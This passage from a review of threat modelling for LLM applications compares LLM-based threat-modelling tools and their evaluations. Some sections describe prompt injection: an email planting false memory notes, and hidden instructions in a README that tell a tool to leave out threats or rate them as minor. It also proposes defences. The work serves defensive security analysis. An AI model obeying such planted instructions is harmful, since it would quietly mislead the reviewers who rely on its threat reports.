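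Practitioners also have trouble getting the documents. A report on threat modelling in organisations by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025) lists the main challenges as obtaining relevant documentation about the system, keeping the scope manageable, extending the work to many teams and following up on the results. The report covers software in general, and documentation is probably harder to get for a rented model, because the missing document may belong to another company. NCSC also found a preference for pragmatic techniques over rigorous processes, which fits the developers' request for templates.

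More recent interviews suggest that security experience doesn't automatically cover language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), researchers asked staff who monitor organisations for attacks about using LLMs in their work. The staff first named the problems they could think of, and the interviewers then showed them five LLM-specific risks, including data leakage and declining performance over time, because security experts might not have thought of these. The interviews were about adopting LLMs, not threat modelling, but a team could use the same order. If everyone writes down threats before anyone opens a catalogue, the catalogue is less likely to limit what they think of.

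### The effect of reading feature documentation

None of these studies compared analysts who were given an LLM supplier's feature documentation with analysts who weren't, so they don't show whether reading about a memory tool or a context window helps people find more valid threats in an LLM application.

There are reasons to expect documentation to help analysts find more threats. Students in Schneider and colleagues' study did better when they had accurate details about the system, and many of the threats to the example assistant are hard to imagine without knowing the feature involved. But the teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study missed most of the threats despite having 50 pages of documentation, and reading more pages could take time away from the analysis. Documentation might even reduce the number of threats analysts report, if its reassurances lead them to rule some out.

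A fair experiment could work like this:

1. Every analyst receives the same description and diagram of an assistant with tools and memory.
2. One group also receives the supplier's pages on those features. A second group receives general security guidance of the same length, so that the amount of reading doesn't explain the result.
3. Both groups have the same total time, including reading, and write down the threats they exclude as well as those they report.
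4. The researchers test the threats on a working copy of the assistant, so that a real threat counts even if no catalogue contains it.
5. Markers who don't know which group an analyst was in count the valid, incorrect and wrongly excluded threats.

Counting the threats that analysts wrongly excluded would show whether the documentation had given them false confidence. The result would also depend on the pages chosen, so the experiment should include some that warn of planted instructions, such as Zep's, and some that don't.

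## Threat models generated by language models

Threat modellers often run out of time before reading all the relevant documentation. Several research groups have therefore built tools in which a language model reads it and drafts a threat model for a person to correct.

### From documents to a list of threats

Most of these tools follow roughly the same steps. For the example assistant, they would be:

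1. The tool gathers the company's diagrams, source code and settings, along with the supplier's manuals.
2. A language model extracts the components and data flows, such as the inbox, the memory store and the flow of a stranger's email into the prompt.
3. The model works through STRIDE or a catalogue such as OWASP's and proposes threats to each component.
4. A person removes wrong threats, adds missing ones and decides what to do about the rest.

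The material is often too long to give the model all at once, so many tools use retrieval-augmented generation. They divide the documents into passages, search for those most similar to the question, and pass only those to the model. This can separate a statement from its exception. For example, the search might return Anthropic's statement that the model never runs anything on its own, but not the next sentence, about code that runs on Anthropic's servers.

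Mistakes in the second step carry over to the third. If the model overlooks the staff member's browser, it won't propose threats to that browser. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that lets people catch such mistakes early. The tool starts from source code and can pause three times: for a review of the components it has found, for an interview about the system, and for a review of the proposed threats.

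### Scoring a generated list

Researchers can score a generated list by precision and recall, just as they score human analysts. Suppose experts have listed 20 threats to the example assistant. A tool reports 25 threats, of which 15 match different entries on the experts' list:

precision = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

recall = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

Recall and precision can each mislead when considered alone. A tool can raise its recall by reporting more threats, but someone then has to read through more wrong ones. It can also raise its precision by reporting only the most obvious threats.

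Both figures also depend on the experts' list. If tests show that 4 of the 10 unmatched threats are real and the experts missed them, precision rises to 19 ÷ 25 = 76 per cent and recall to 19 ÷ 24 ≈ 79 per cent, although the tool's output is the same. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models proposed some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their work lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

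Experts may also divide threats differently. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to the same processes, the resulting threats differed in abstraction and detail. One list might have a single entry for prompt injection, while another has separate entries for prompt injection through emails, notes and tool results. A tool that reports "prompt injection" would match the first list's only entry for it, but perhaps only a third of the second list's entries.

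A person or program must then decide whether two descriptions refer to the same threat. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) automated this in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, using models that measure how similar sentences are. This makes a large comparison practical, but similar sentences can describe different threats. For example, "a customer reads a note about staff" and "staff read a note about a customer" share most of their words.

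### From early prototypes to tests against known flaws

Elsharef, Zeng and Gu presented an early system in *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from February 2024. The system used Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023, to answer questions about 12 design documents, using text retrieved from the documents and from a public database of software flaws. The researchers asked six questions about each document, 72 in total, and the two people who judged the answers accepted over 75 per cent of them.

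That figure measures whether answers met the judges' expectations, not how many threats the system found. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a later benchmark for threat modelling of cloud systems, criticises the work for lacking a comprehensive evaluation procedure. Retrieval shortened the answers from an average of 253 words to 74, and sometimes led the model to respond that a document didn't contain the answer.

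In the first trial of ThreMoLIA, a threat modelling tool for applications built on language models, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a description of one simple application. The model generated questions about whether to analyse the whole system or one component, and which catalogue to use. The researchers found the results encouraging but reported no scores.

The tool in *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025), which adds a seventh class to STRIDE, uses three vision models trained to find threats in architecture diagrams and a fourth model to combine their answers. In the published prompt, the fourth model receives the three sets of predictions but not the diagram, so it can't check whether a component exists.

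The researchers used about 1,200 automatically generated examples, keeping a sixth for testing. They describe ASTRIDE as accurate, and their evaluation first measures how closely the vision models learned to reproduce the labels in the generated data. But a model can reproduce the labels well even if the labels omit threats an expert would include.

Mollaeefar and colleagues collected 56 threat models from six tools for two applications with biometric authentication, and compared them with four sets of threats representing novice and expert analysts. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools did poorly overall and were worst at finding expert-level threats. How researchers prompted a model mattered about as much as its ability to reason.

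A year after ThreMoLIA's first trial, its developers tested it on two applications with deliberate flaws, which avoided the problem of expert lists. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares ThreMoLIA, now running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram. One of the test applications, VulnBank, is an imitation bank with an AI customer support service.

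| Application | Tool | Known flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some extra documentation | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more extra documentation | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results combined | 58 of 63 |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

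Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI support service, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all of them. Across the two applications, ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA's total would be 53 without the extra documentation, which Microsoft's tool did not receive.

In the VulnBank test, adding documentation helped the tool find eight more flaws, but a second addition brought no further gain. However, the test used the project's own documentation and covered only one application and one tool.

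Adamov and colleagues measured only something like recall and didn't count wrong threats. An expert marked a flaw as covered if any threat described it or the condition that made it possible, so one broad threat could cover several flaws. GPT-5 may also have learned about these public applications during training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. *ACSE-Eval* raises the same concern about many security benchmarks, where a model that remembers the answer can seem to understand the system.

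Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample cloud applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because they had no list of known threats to compare the results with, they had three language models rate each result from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant acceptable and 0.75 good. A fourth could confirm or lower the ratings. The researchers also gave the whole task to a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent in one conversation.

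| | ThreatForest | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Links to known attack techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time per application | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

ThreatForest produced far more material, but the simpler approach scored higher on three of the four measures at about a sixth of the cost. The score of 0.29 means the raters could defend only 29 per cent of the links between attack steps and MITRE's catalogue of techniques. ThreatForest makes these links with a small model that compares texts, whereas Claude named the techniques itself in the single conversation. The task is also difficult for large models, and *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research on real attacks, lists it among the remaining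 problems.

These scores don't measure how many threats ThreatForest missed. It produced exactly 12 threats for every application, from a travel service to a car factory, so the number probably depends more on the tool than on the application. The raters may also share blind spots with the model they judged. A judge from a different model family gave the same rating only about half the time, though it rarely differed by more than one level.

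### Where generated threat models go wrong

The most common defect in ThreatForest's threat statements was a reference to technology that the tool hadn't found in the application. This happened even though ordinary code checks that each threat refers to components from the scan. Perhaps that code checks only the list of affected components and not the wording of the threat.

A tool modelling threats to the example assistant might describe an attack on a payment database that doesn't exist. Staff who know the system would quickly notice, but smaller invented details are harder to catch. Elsharef and colleagues' system expanded "MTKs" in Intel's documentation as "Migration Trust Anchors" instead of "Migration Transport Keys", then explained how these anchors protected other keys. A reviewer who didn't know the product could easily believe this explanation.

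Generic threats are a different problem because they are usually true but not specific enough to be useful. Elsharef and colleagues' system was asked which vulnerabilities three kinds of network had in common. It gave improper authentication and information disclosure, which the judges rejected as too general. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description should identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, explain why the threat matters and fit the system being modelled.

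The example company can work out what to change if a threat is specific, such as "A stranger's email can plant a note with a false address, because the notes handler accepts writes in sessions that read outside mail". A threat like "An attacker could use prompt injection to steal data" is too general for this because it applies to almost any assistant.

To write the second description, a model needs information about the notes handler. A tool that reads only diagrams won't have the necessary details unless someone has noted on the diagram that the handler accepts such writes and that the tokenizer's splitting option misses some tokens. Adding every manual doesn't fully solve the problem. Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that too much material can dilute important details, and that anything beyond the model's token limit may be cut off.

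A model may also fill gaps with API details from its training data, which can be out of date. For example, it might suggest which messages to protect based on OpenAI's earlier rule for automatic truncation. The company could require the tool to cite a page and the date it was read for every documented assumption, which would at least let a reviewer see which claims came from training data.

Some companies may prefer to run a small model themselves, because design documents can reveal weaknesses to whoever receives them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight relatively small open models in 52 configurations. The models only had to sort six known threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE classes. Some invented classes or gave explanations that contradicted their answers. Models trained on security or telecommunications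 texts weren't consistently better than general ones. Larger models usually did better, but the researchers considered the gains "neither consistent nor sufficient" for reliable threat modelling. The test doesn't show how the largest models would do, or how well any of the models would find threats themselves.

### Indirect evidence on how models use documentation

*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models learn an unfamiliar API. The task was programming, not threat modelling. Two coding agents, one running GPT-5.4 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, used 51 frameworks for building AI agents. Each coding agent wrote one program per framework for each of four benchmarks, making 408 attempts per condition. An attempt succeeded if the program passed validation and used the framework's own functions.

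| Material available | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Source code only | 164 of 408 (40%) |
| None | 136 of 408 (33%) |
| Documentation only | 114 of 408 (28%) |

The agents did worse with documentation than with nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the minimal examples in many manuals, which the agents copied while barely adapting them to the task. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test documentation without the examples. The difference between 28 and 33 per cent is also small enough to be due to chance, which is a less likely explanation for the advantage of source code.

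Without any material, the agents had to rely on their training, and they succeeded more often with popular frameworks. A threat modelling tool's training might similarly have covered a widely used API well and the courier's API hardly at all.

If such a tool relies on examples in the same way, it could mistake a supplier's sample, such as one of Anthropic's demonstration memory stores, for a description of the company's system. The tool should therefore receive the company's code and settings along with the manuals.

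### Instructions planted in the documents

The documents may contain injected instructions. The example company might give its tool the courier's integration guide, or a README file that came with a downloaded library. Either could contain hidden instructions for the model to leave out threats to the component it describes or to rate them as minor. An omitted threat is harder to notice than a false one, which appears in the report where someone can question it.

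Leo and colleagues assume that the user trusts the model's supplier and that attackers are outsiders who target the application under analysis. These assumptions don't cover text written by outsiders in the application's own files. ThreatForest restricts its file reader to the project's directory, which limits what a model misled by such text can read, but the model could still omit a threat.

The company could run the tool once with outsiders' documents and once without them, then look into any threat that disappears when those documents are included. Ordinary code could also list every component and data flow for which the tool listed no threats, so that a person has to explain each gap. The tool doesn't need passwords, customer records or the ability to send email, so it shouldn't have them.

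### Cost, updates and expert judgement

ThreatForest costs $7.78 a run, so the company could run it every week for about $405 a year. Elsharef and colleagues cite research in which people needed at least 45 hours to create a threat model. Frequent updates matter because a supplier can change a default or a tool description at any time, and few companies would call a meeting for each change. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want ThreMoLIA to regenerate the threat model automatically whenever the system gains a component, and people to review it at their next session.

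The price doesn't include that review. If someone spent one minute on each of ThreatForest's 240 attack steps, checking one application would take four hours. A regenerated list may also word old threats differently, which makes real changes harder to spot. The company could save time by keeping the approved threat model and asking the tool only for threats that a change adds, removes or affects.

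Experts know things that may not be in any document, such as which customer records would do the most harm if they leaked, or which approval step staff usually skip. Mollaeefar and colleagues' results suggest that tools are weakest where expertise matters most. However, many companies have no such expert. The student teams that Scandariato and colleagues studied found only about a third of the threats. That figure can't be compared directly with ThreMoLIA's coverage, because the systems and reference lists were different, but beginners would probably benefit from a second list from a tool.

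For the first version of its threat model, the example company could have staff list the threats they can think of before they see the tool's list, as they would before opening a catalogue. The single-conversation approach would be a sensible start, given its price and scores. Staff could then use a copy of the assistant to test the threats that only the tool found, and work out why the tool missed the ones that only they found. If the tool hadn't been given the relevant settings or manual page, they could add that material before the next run.
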